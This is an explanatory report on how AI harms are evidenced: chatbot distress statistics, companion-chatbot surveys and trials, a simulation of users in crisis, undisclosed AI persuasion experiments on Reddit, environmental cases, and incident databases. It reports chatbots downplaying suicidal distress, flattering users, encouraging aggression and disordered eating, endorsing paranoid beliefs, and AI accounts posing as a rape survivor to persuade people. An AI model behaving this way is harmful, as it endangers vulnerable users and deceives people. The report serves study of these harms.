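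An organization can also replace human help with a chatbot. NEDA closed its telephone helpline after more than 20 years while it was promoting Tessa, and a March 2023 email to volunteers described a pivot toward AI-assisted technology. Michigan Public reported that Thompson later said closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Either way, people who had relied on the helpline lost it, and the chatbot lasted only a few more weeks.

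### Limits of case reports and court files

A single well-documented case can show one way that harm can happen. Developers don't need to know how many people have replaced salt with bromide before they train a chatbot to ask what a chemical is for. Cases are also useful for finding hazards that nobody thought to test for, such as a supplier's upgrade that turns a chatbot into a different kind of system.

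Case reports and lawsuits, like accident investigations, can't show how common the harm is. Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, journals publish unusual ones, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. The number of lawsuits also depends on publicity and on how actively law firms look for clients.

Chatbots are so widely used that some users will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT in August 2025. If these users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average, there would be about 70,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of those people might have mentioned their distress to it. Chatbot use before a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, and the chatbot's actual messages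 are much more informative.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. People who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who reported a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user, write that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones that got worse. The distinction matters for treatment and for estimating who is at risk, but a conversation that made an existing illness worse was still a contributing factor.

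## Surveys, trials and simulations of psychological harm

Individual cases can show that a chatbot encouraged a dangerous belief, but not how many users chatbots harm. Companies can count conversations that contain signs of distress, and surveys can compare people who use AI in different ways. Randomized trials can test whether a chatbot changes how people feel, though so far they have mostly measured loneliness and mood, not psychosis or suicide.

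### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the most widely available company figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

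Such small shares are hard to measure. Suppose that a share $p$ of users really are planning suicide, that the detection system catches a fraction $s$ of them, and that it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everyone else. The share it flags is

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

If 0.05 percent of users are planning suicide and the system catches them all but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it will flag 0.15 percent of users, and two-thirds of those will be false alarms. If the system makes no false alarms but catches only half the real cases, it will flag 0.15 percent of users when the true share is 0.3 percent. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives and that the estimates may change materially. In a later post, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many messages, so a count of explicit statements will miss some people. The 2025 figures also describe an earlier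 set of users and models.

Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many ChatGPT had harmed. Many people were in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may feel better afterward. If ChatGPT made 2 percent of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate worse and helped 5 percent, it would harm 24,000 people and help 60,000. The estimate would be the same if those percentages were reversed. It also leaves out people who are harmed without showing these signs, such as the man who replaced his table salt with bromide.

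OpenAI also tested how its model responds to such users. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found that 91 percent of the new model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. The standards are also debatable, since clinicians who rated responses in this and other mental health tests agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

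### Loneliness and AI companions

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion had one too.

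The link could run in either direction. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots because nobody else is available, or teenagers who spend their evenings with chatbots may see less of their friends and become lonely. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. For example, not having a trusted adult outside the family was strongly associated with having no strong friendships of any kind. Family finances, safety at home and close relationships had the strongest links with how young people rated their lives, according to Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary. The researchers said their findings could not determine which explanation was right.

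Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence than surveying them once. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing. But the researchers measured time with others and final wellbeing in the same survey, so low wellbeing could have led people to see friends less and talk to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not complete the second survey.

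### Randomized trials

Random assignment deals with this problem because lonely people are about equally likely to end up in each group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by MIT and OpenAI, assigned people to different ways of talking to ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) altered a language model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder toward its users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants.

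| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | Slightly less loneliness with voice than with text; slightly more with personal topics than with a free choice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
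| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Warmer or colder versions of a model | About 6 points more sadness at parting, out of 100, with warmer versions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 for two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness lower by 0.10 standard deviations after the longer break |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations would make the average person who gave up AI for two weeks less lonely than about 54 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Those who gave up AI also saw more people in person, and some said they asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks,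 so the result suggests that AI can displace human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend.

Participants in the trial knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which may have influenced their answers. About 26 percent of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the others. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably excluded the people most attached to AI. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. The change in loneliness was small and temporary, whereas psychological harm means lasting distress.

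In the MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign them to heavy use, so the trial doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although they would be expected to if those minutes were making them lonely. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more. The trial by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

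The warm and cold versions of the model show that attachment can grow without benefiting users. At first, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that chose its models by first impressions would overestimate how much people would like the warmer ones a month later. Over the same month, users of the warmer versions became sadder at the end of conversations. Regular conversations produced no detectable improvement in psychological or social health.

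Some experiments have found that companion chatbots temporarily relieve loneliness, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But in one study it describes, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social contacts but spent no less time with others. In the trial where people gave up AI, by contrast, they saw more of others, perhaps because giving up AI changes more of a person's day than adding flattery to a chatbot.

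Chatbots designed for a psychological purpose have had more encouraging results. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, users with depression reported an average drop in symptoms of 51 percent, a larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate a therapy's benefit. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages in case they had to step in. The trial therefore supports only the supervised use of a chatbot designed for therapy, by people with known conditions.

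Healthy people may benefit too. The review reports that a wellness companion app improved college students' wellbeing over six weeks, compared with students who did not get the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of one such app, Flourish. Its chatbot talks briefly with students and then leads them into short exercises, which give them something to do besides keep talking.

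### Simulated users in crisis

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, most of them at MIT, simulated vulnerable users because researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal person to a dangerous chatbot. They began with 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios.

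GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. The researchers sent these messages to four language models and collected 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more likely, made it less likely or had little effect. It rated 53 percent of replies as helpful, 10 percent as neutral and 37 percent as harmful, not counting the opening small talk. The researchers sorted the 51,693 harmful replies into four groups.

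| Failure | Share of harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down distress | 35% | Praising a suicidal user's "practical" step of putting papers in order for a niece |
| Unhelpful support | 30% | Encouraging a user's attachment to a discontinued AI |
| Encouraging aggression | 22% | Telling a girl who had shoved her father that she had set a boundary |
| Supporting disordered eating | 13% | Congratulating a user on avoiding a sandwich |

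The models varied widely. GPT-5 produced 8.5 percent of the harmful replies, while Euryale, a model popular for role-play, produced 41 percent. One model often answered only that it couldn't help, which avoids bad advice but leaves a person in crisis without support. Replies were generally worse early on, when users hinted at their distress, than later, when they described it openly. A developer that tests models only with explicit statements about suicide would miss many of these failures.

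However, the simulated users got worse on a fixed schedule, even after an excellent reply, so the experiment can't show that any reply changed what happened next. GPT-5-mini predicted which replies would be harmful, and its instructions included the expected outcome but not the earlier conversation. Knowing that a user will attempt suicide makes it easier to see a folder of papers as a warning. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may favor OpenAI's models. They tested the models without the instructions that companies normally add to their products. Every scenario was a crisis, so 37 percent is not an estimate of how often chatbots give harmful replies in ordinary use.

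### Why the averages and the cases differ

The trials found small average effects, while the lawsuits describe deaths. Both could be accurate if severe harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot triggered a serious psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000. The four trials in the table enrolled 3,817 people, so even if all of them had used it throughout, the probability of seeing no such crisis would be

$$e^{-3817/10000} \approx 0.68$$

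Among 800 million users, the same risk would produce 80,000 crises. The trials therefore provide almost no reassurance about rare, severe harm.

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The lawsuits describe much heavier use over months of emotional conversations, often by people who were already unwell. A result for typical users may not apply to these people.

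The two kinds of evidence are more consistent on how harm could happen. The trial in which people gave up AI supports the idea that chatbots displace human contact, and in the simulation some models endorsed paranoid beliefs, as the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT did. But the simulation does not independently confirm the lawsuits' claims, because some of its 18 cases come from the same families' allegations.

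OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Although replies in the simulation mostly improved until the most extreme stage, the simulation barely tested this weakness, because its conversations averaged only about 18 exchanges and later messages contained more obvious signs of danger. OpenAI later estimated that its newer models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. That estimate doesn't contradict complaints about the older GPT-4o.

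### Experiments on people who did not agree to them

Research on chatbots can itself distress people, so the MIT and OpenAI trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) obtained ethics approval and participants' explicit consent. Two other experiments became notorious because critics said the people involved had not properly consented.

Koko is an online service where people in distress receive supportive messages from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Human helpers could edit or reject the drafts. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than those written by humans alone, but Morris wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine was involved. Critics took this to mean that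 Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris replied that the feature was optional, that users knew about it, and that the trial was exempt from the usual consent rules. The main harm critics claimed was a loss of trust. Nobody has published evidence that a recipient's condition got worse, though the high ratings don't rule this out, because people can like a message that doesn't help them.

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. Some comments were tailored to personal details that another model had inferred from a user's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it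 had ended. They called it psychological manipulation of people who had never agreed to be research subjects.

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They said that a university ethics committee had approved it, that a person had checked every comment for harmful content, and that asking for consent would have made the results unrealistic. They also argued that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be before malicious actors use it. The university warned the lead researcher but considered the risk of harm minimal. The researchers later agreed not to publish.

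Realism is a reasonable argument for hiding a study's purpose, but a weaker one for posing as a rape survivor to people who may be survivors themselves. Researchers also can't learn how readers felt afterward by checking comments before posting them. In a trial with consent, they can survey participants and follow up with anyone who seems worse. The Zurich team had no such arrangement with the forum's users, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that no one was harmed.

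## Evidence on environmental harm

Environmental damage often goes unrecorded unless somebody looks for it, whereas people in distress can answer a survey or sue. Incident databases, regulators' files and ecological journals contain only a handful of cases in which an AI system may have caused such damage while being tested or giving advice, and most involve a single animal or field.

### What the databases contain

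*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into a list of 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. For each incident, it recorded only the subject most directly harmed. In only 32 incidents, about 0.4 percent, was that subject "more-than-human", such as an animal, plant or ecosystem. Pollution that made residents ill would count as harm to people.

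MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of each incident and gives only one a score above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. It covers 1,600 incidents and relies on a language model to classify them, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

The table lists the closest matches in the AI Incident Database.

| Case | Role of the AI | Reported harm | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
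| Sesame field in Anhui, China | Advisory: an app recommended herbicides | A farmer lost about 25 acres of crops | Whether anything beyond his property suffered |
| Duck in Austin, Texas | Testing: an Avride car with a safety operator | A nesting duck died | Whether an ordinary driver would have avoided it |
| Dog in Oregon | Advisory: veterinary software classified a tumor as inflammation | The dog needed a second operation and died of complications | The account rests on the animal hospital's allegations |
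| Peat map of England | Advisory: officials reportedly used its data | Farmers and conservationists lost trust | Whether any decision based on it damaged land |

A wild duck died in March 2026 in a reported collision with an Avride car. Avride confirmed to Axios that it was investigating a "wildlife collision" and had paused testing nearby, but denied a resident's claim that the car had run a stop sign. It later excluded streets near a nearby lake from its operating area. NHTSA's reporting rules cover injured people and damaged property, so the duck's death alone would probably not require a report.

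The peat map in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1159* came from Natural England, the government's conservation adviser. An inaccurate map could lead officials to protect or restore the wrong land, but the reported consequences are confusion and lost trust.

Other entries show that databases can define environmental harm loosely. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and classify news reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Animal Images Cause Harm to Wildlife and Humans* (2026) counts fake wildlife pictures as an incident because they allegedly encouraged people to approach animals unsafely. The monitor classifies OECD's *Robotic Lawn Mowers Cause Harm to Hedgehogs* (2026) as a hazard, despite its title, because the underlying article discussed only potential harm.

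### Herbicide advice for a sesame field

On July 10, 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu asked an AI app how to remove weeds and pests from his sesame field with a drone. The app's plan included fomesafen, a herbicide, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. Wu sprayed the whole field, and by the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians who inspected the field blamed fomesafen, a herbicide that can kill an entire sesame crop. The estimated loss was 150,000 yuan. The timing and the inspection make it likely that the herbicide killed the crop, but it is less clear why the app recommended it. The company told reporters that its AI had no knowledge base of its own and relied on public information from the internet, but the AI Incident Database's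 *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which product Wu used.

Wu was skeptical of the app at first, but after about a year of useful answers he stopped checking its advice, a typical case of automation complacency. A notice at the top of the chat window warned that the content might contain errors and that users should verify it, but Wu said he had not paid attention to it. A farmer can't tell from a general warning above every answer which answer is dangerous. A specific warning about fomesafen and sesame might have stopped him.

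The loss of a sesame field in Anhui after AI-generated pesticide advice was mainly damage to property. Published accounts mention no tests of the soil, nearby water or insects, so any wider damage is unknown. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) also classifies the incident as economic and property harm, but overstates the field's size sixfold. The field measured 150 mu (a Chinese unit of area), or about 25 acres.

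### Cameras that stop wind turbines for eagles

The evidence on eagles and wind turbines is more detailed because people searched for carcasses before and after an AI system came into use. The Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming installed IdentiFlight, a camera system that detects flying objects, classifies them and decides whether to slow or stop individual turbines. IdentiFlight had a testing role because researchers were evaluating it on working turbines among wild eagles, though it acts by itself instead of advising anyone.

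*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021) compared deaths at this wind farm with deaths at another one 15 kilometers away that had no such system. The comparison site was meant to show how deaths would have changed without the cameras. The researchers adjusted the counts for carcasses that searchers had missed and for the number of turbines and years. Deaths fell by 63 percent at the site with cameras and rose by 113 percent at the other, the 2021 paper reports. The reduction relative to the comparison site is therefore

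$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.63}{1 + 1.13} \approx 0.83$$

The published figure is 82 percent, presumably because the researchers used unrounded numbers. For every ten eagle deaths before the cameras were installed, there were still about four afterward over the same amount of turbine operation. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the researchers cautioned that the technology was not a panacea.

#### The dispute over the comparison site

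The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the cameras. The last row of this table is hypothetical.

| Assumed change in deaths without cameras | Resulting reduction due to cameras |
|---|---|
| Up 113%, as at the comparison site | 83% |
| No change | 63% |
| Down 50%, for instance because fewer eagles visited | 26% |

*Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate* criticizes the 2021 paper for giving no evidence that deaths at the two sites would have changed in exactly the same way. It adds that the change at the comparison site depends strongly on the arbitrary date that separates "before" from "after", and that 7 of 42 reported deaths are missing from the data without a clear explanation. It concludes that the data do not support the claimed reduction.

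The reanalysis also criticizes the 2021 paper for overstating its precision, and a rough calculation supports this. The paper reports that deaths at the site with cameras fell by 59 to 66 percent. Under the Poisson model, even if all 42 deaths had happened at that site, evenly divided between the two periods, chance alone would widen the range to about 32 to 80 percent. A range as narrow as the published one would require about 1,750 deaths. The published range may reflect only the uncertainty about missed carcasses.

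McClure, Martinson and Katzner (2022) repeated the analysis with more recent data and several changes that others had suggested. They found an 85 percent reduction in eagle deaths, or 4.91 fewer a year relative to the comparison site, according to the USGS. The additional data make chance a less likely explanation, but they can't show that deaths at the two sites would have changed in the same way without the cameras. Switching the cameras on and off at random would be a better test, though it would leave some eagles unprotected. The cameras may well have prevented some deaths, but the evidence does not establish how many.

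#### Failing to prevent a death

If the cameras miss an eagle and a blade kills it, the eagle would also have died without the cameras. The miss shows that the safeguard is imperfect, but not that the AI caused an extra death. The sesame case is different, because Wu would probably not have sprayed fomesafen on his crop without the app's plan.

As with a poor sepsis alert, people may rely on the cameras instead of something better. If a company dismissed its human eagle spotters because it had cameras, or regulators let it build on a migration route for the same reason, eagles that the cameras missed could die when they would otherwise have survived. An evaluation should therefore compare the cameras with the protection they replaced, as well as with no protection.

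### Gas turbines for AI data centers

Training, testing and running AI models requires power and water. The resulting pollution is better documented than environmental damage from AI errors, partly because generators may need permits and neighbors can sue. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX, has powered data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, with its own gas turbines.

xAI ran as many as 35 turbines without permits or pollution controls at its South Memphis site, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025). County officials maintained that the turbines did not need permits, although longstanding federal policy required them, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. In July 2025, the county approved 15 turbines with equipment to limit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, the Tri-State Defender reported.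 The company told WREG that the site would be the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

xAI then installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its Colossus 2 data center. A complaint by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that the company installed and started 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Mississippi regulators maintain that temporary turbines did not need one, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1677*. The state later approved 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, when about 20 were already running, E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports. At full power all year, they would generate roughly as much electricity as a million American homes use.

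The NAACP (2026) and other groups appealed that permit in April. The US Justice Department has asked a court to dismiss the separate lawsuit over the unpermitted turbines. Later counts put the number of turbines in Southaven at 57 or 59. According to OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026), the company has committed to removing 69 unpermitted turbines from the two areas by July 2027.

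Floodlight used a drone with a thermal camera to show that turbines in Southaven were running. Such images and the permits are good evidence of what xAI operated and under what rules, but not of how much pollution residents breathed or whether it made anyone ill. Establishing those would require air measurements near homes, ideally from before and after the turbines started, and an analysis of health records that accounts for traffic and other industry.

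Damage to water is harder to link to AI. Environmental Health News reports that large data centers can use millions of gallons of water for cooling and discharge warm water containing salts and chemicals. It also reports that Amazon agreed to a $20.5 million settlement over a data center in Oregon. According to TechSpot, the city of Cheyenne suspended data center wastewater discharges after tracing a rare bacterium. Data centers also store files and run ordinary websites, so neither case necessarily involves AI.

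### Whether the footprint counts as harm from AI

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes harm to property, communities or the environment in its definition of an AI incident. The monitor counts the xAI turbines because the AI system's operation depends on them. Residents breathe the turbines' pollution regardless of whether Grok's answers are right. The argument for counting the turbines is that xAI chose how large a data center to build and how to power it, so the pollution was a foreseeable result of developing Grok.

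CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines harm more narrowly. Its taxonomy, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system. On a strict reading, harm from the turbines doesn't qualify, because they would produce the same exhaust if they powered a steel mill.

The narrower definition is more useful for assessing a system on trial or in an advisory role. Pollution controls would make the air in Southaven cleaner, but a more accurate Grok would not. Combining the two kinds of harm would also let a few large data centers dominate the figures and hide how little anyone knows about damage from bad advice. The footprint still needs to be measured and limited, but an environmental permit suits this better than a safety case for the chatbot. The distinction is imperfect because a developer that trained a smaller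 model or ran fewer tests would need less power.

### Why there are so few cases

Incident databases are poorly suited to recording slow damage. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that the event is sudden. Water pollution that builds up over ten years may never produce such an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem with incidents involving children, where databases are skewed toward acute, alarming events over harms that accumulate.

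Environmental damage also often has many possible causes. If fish die downstream of a farm that uses AI to schedule irrigation, the cause could be the schedule, a heat wave or a neighbor's fertilizer. Researchers could not agree on whether the cameras in Wyoming had reduced eagle deaths, even with regular carcass searches and a comparison site.

Animals can't complain, so their injuries usually become known only if a person cares enough to report them. The AI Incident Database has seven reports about a well-known neighborhood cat that a Waymo driverless taxi killed in San Francisco, four about the Austin duck and one about the dog in Oregon. Wu came forward because the dead plants were his livelihood. Allmendinger and colleagues found a related pattern in companies' financial filings, which disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to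 society, such as disinformation. They suggest that companies disclose a harm mainly when someone can make them pay for it.

Developers also have little obligation to keep records. They generally don't have to publish problems they find in testing, and most AI systems fall outside incident reporting rules, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Even where the law covers serious environmental harm, somebody has to notice the damage and connect it to the software. Coghlan and Parker (2023) describe how AI could harm animals, but *The Animal AI Incident Observatory*, a proposal for a public database, says there is no central record of such cases.

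Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. Researchers could learn more by monitoring trials directly, as they did in Wyoming. In a trial of AI advice on spraying, for example, they could test soil and water and count insects before and after, on farms that use the advice and on several that don't.

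## Incident databases and reporting duties

Many of the environmental cases came from incident databases, which researchers also use to study harm to people. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. Companies don't have to report to any of them, so the databases depend mainly on journalists, volunteers and published documents. Some laws require companies to report certain harms from certain systems, but those reports may never become public.

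### What the databases count

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions that the databases use.

| Database | What counts as an incident | Main sources | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Public submissions and published documents, which editors review | Included |
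| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Public submissions | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm | News articles, which language models sort | Listed separately as hazards |

These differences affect the totals. By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database went up to 1,697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The OECD monitor listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards in July, including an open letter in which economists warned of job losses. AIAAIC also includes potential harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) studied 202 AIAAIC cases about privacy and ethics, including some in which officials were only investigating a risk.

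The AI Incident Database uses a narrower definition of a near miss. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for something outside the system that prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

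This rule is awkward for systems that a person supervises. Under the guide, an AI system can include its human operators, so an editor could treat a safety operator who brakes in time, or a doctor who rejects a dangerous recommendation, as a built-in safeguard and leave the event out. Including such events would help show how often a system depends on the person watching it. Even when a near miss qualifies, the sources may not give enough detail to identify it. An older label in the AI Incident Database marks 41 incidents as involving harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

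The databases also count repeated events differently. The AI Incident Database gives an event one number and attaches later articles, lawsuits and recalls to it. If the same system again causes a similar harm in a similar way, editors normally record it as a *variant* of the first incident. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as one incident and give an important event within it a separate number.

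The OECD's incident monitor uses language models to group news articles about the same event, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events, so coverage of a court ruling two years after a death could be counted as a second incident. The monitor can also undercount. Its entry *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* records all 16 Avride crashes as one incident.

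### Merging the databases

Allmendinger and colleagues had to settle these questions before merging the databases into their list of 9,001 incidents. They counted each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, including any later lawsuit or investigation. They also screened the OECD's entries to check that harm had occurred and that AI had contributed. The OECD supplied 6,129 of the incidents, and the other two databases supplied the rest. A language model did most of the classification. Its agreement with a human on a sample of 100 incidents was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

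The researchers then checked what companies had told investors. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare a company's US securities filings from before and after the event. The company reported the incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention even the general type of risk in its filings before the incident or in its next regular filing.

Anyone who relied on financial filings would miss nearly all of these incidents, but this does not mean that companies concealed 98 percent of them from the authorities. Securities filings have to cover what matters to investors, and one crash or one harmful answer rarely matters to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. A company may still have reported a crash to NHTSA or an injury to the FDA.

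A general warning is also a poor substitute for a report, because it doesn't reveal that a particular accident happened. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, compared with 41 percent at Meta. The comparison leaves out companies that don't file with the US securities regulator. One was OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet.

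### Why incident counts are not rates

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns against reading incident counts as rates. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The researchers assigned each incident one main type of harm to the child where they could. Damage to dignity or identity, mostly through sexualized images or sexual exploitation, was the most common type, with 475 incidents. Psychological harm accounted for 409 and physical harm for 85.

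These counts include only incidents that became public. A school can discover fake nude images of its students in a day, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that a journalist could report. Suppose that one in ten physical injuries becomes public but only one in 1,000 cases of psychological harm does. The 85 published injuries would then represent 850 injuries, and the 409 published cases of psychological harm would represent 409,000. Psychological harm would be about 480 times as common as physical injury, compared with about five times in the published counts.

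The researchers classified the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, whose mother sued Character.AI, as physical harm because he died. Someone who looked only at the 409 psychological cases would therefore miss one of the best-known cases of alleged psychological harm from a chatbot.

The study also shows how an incident record can preserve a mistaken explanation. Three reviewers had canceled the gun alert at Kenwood High School, but the principal had not seen the cancellation. The study, citing AIAAIC, nevertheless lists the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing failure. A developer who relied on the study might add another reviewer, which would not fix the problem.

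The researchers treat their findings about causes as provisional. Two people labeled the incidents independently, and their agreement on the main failure was 0.67, the lowest level usually accepted for even tentative conclusions.

### Labels for tests and advice

Researchers sort incidents with *taxonomies*, or standard sets of categories. Some group incidents by cause, such as biased data, and others by harm. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) proposes another set of harm categories, which AIAAIC helped to write. Using several taxonomies is reasonable because an engineer looking for faulty sensors and an official counting injuries need different categories. But Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has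 applied any one taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database.

The database's main fields identify the developer, the organization or person using the system, the people harmed and the system itself. They don't record whether the system was on trial or whether a person made the final decision, so harm from testing and advice is particularly hard to find.

The AI Incident Database has optional labels, designed by CSET, for systems in testing and advisory roles. Annotators can record whether developers or users were testing the system, and whether the test took place in controlled or operational conditions. They can also distinguish a system that acts alone, one that a person monitors and can override, and one that only makes suggestions. Annotators have applied these labels to only part of the database.

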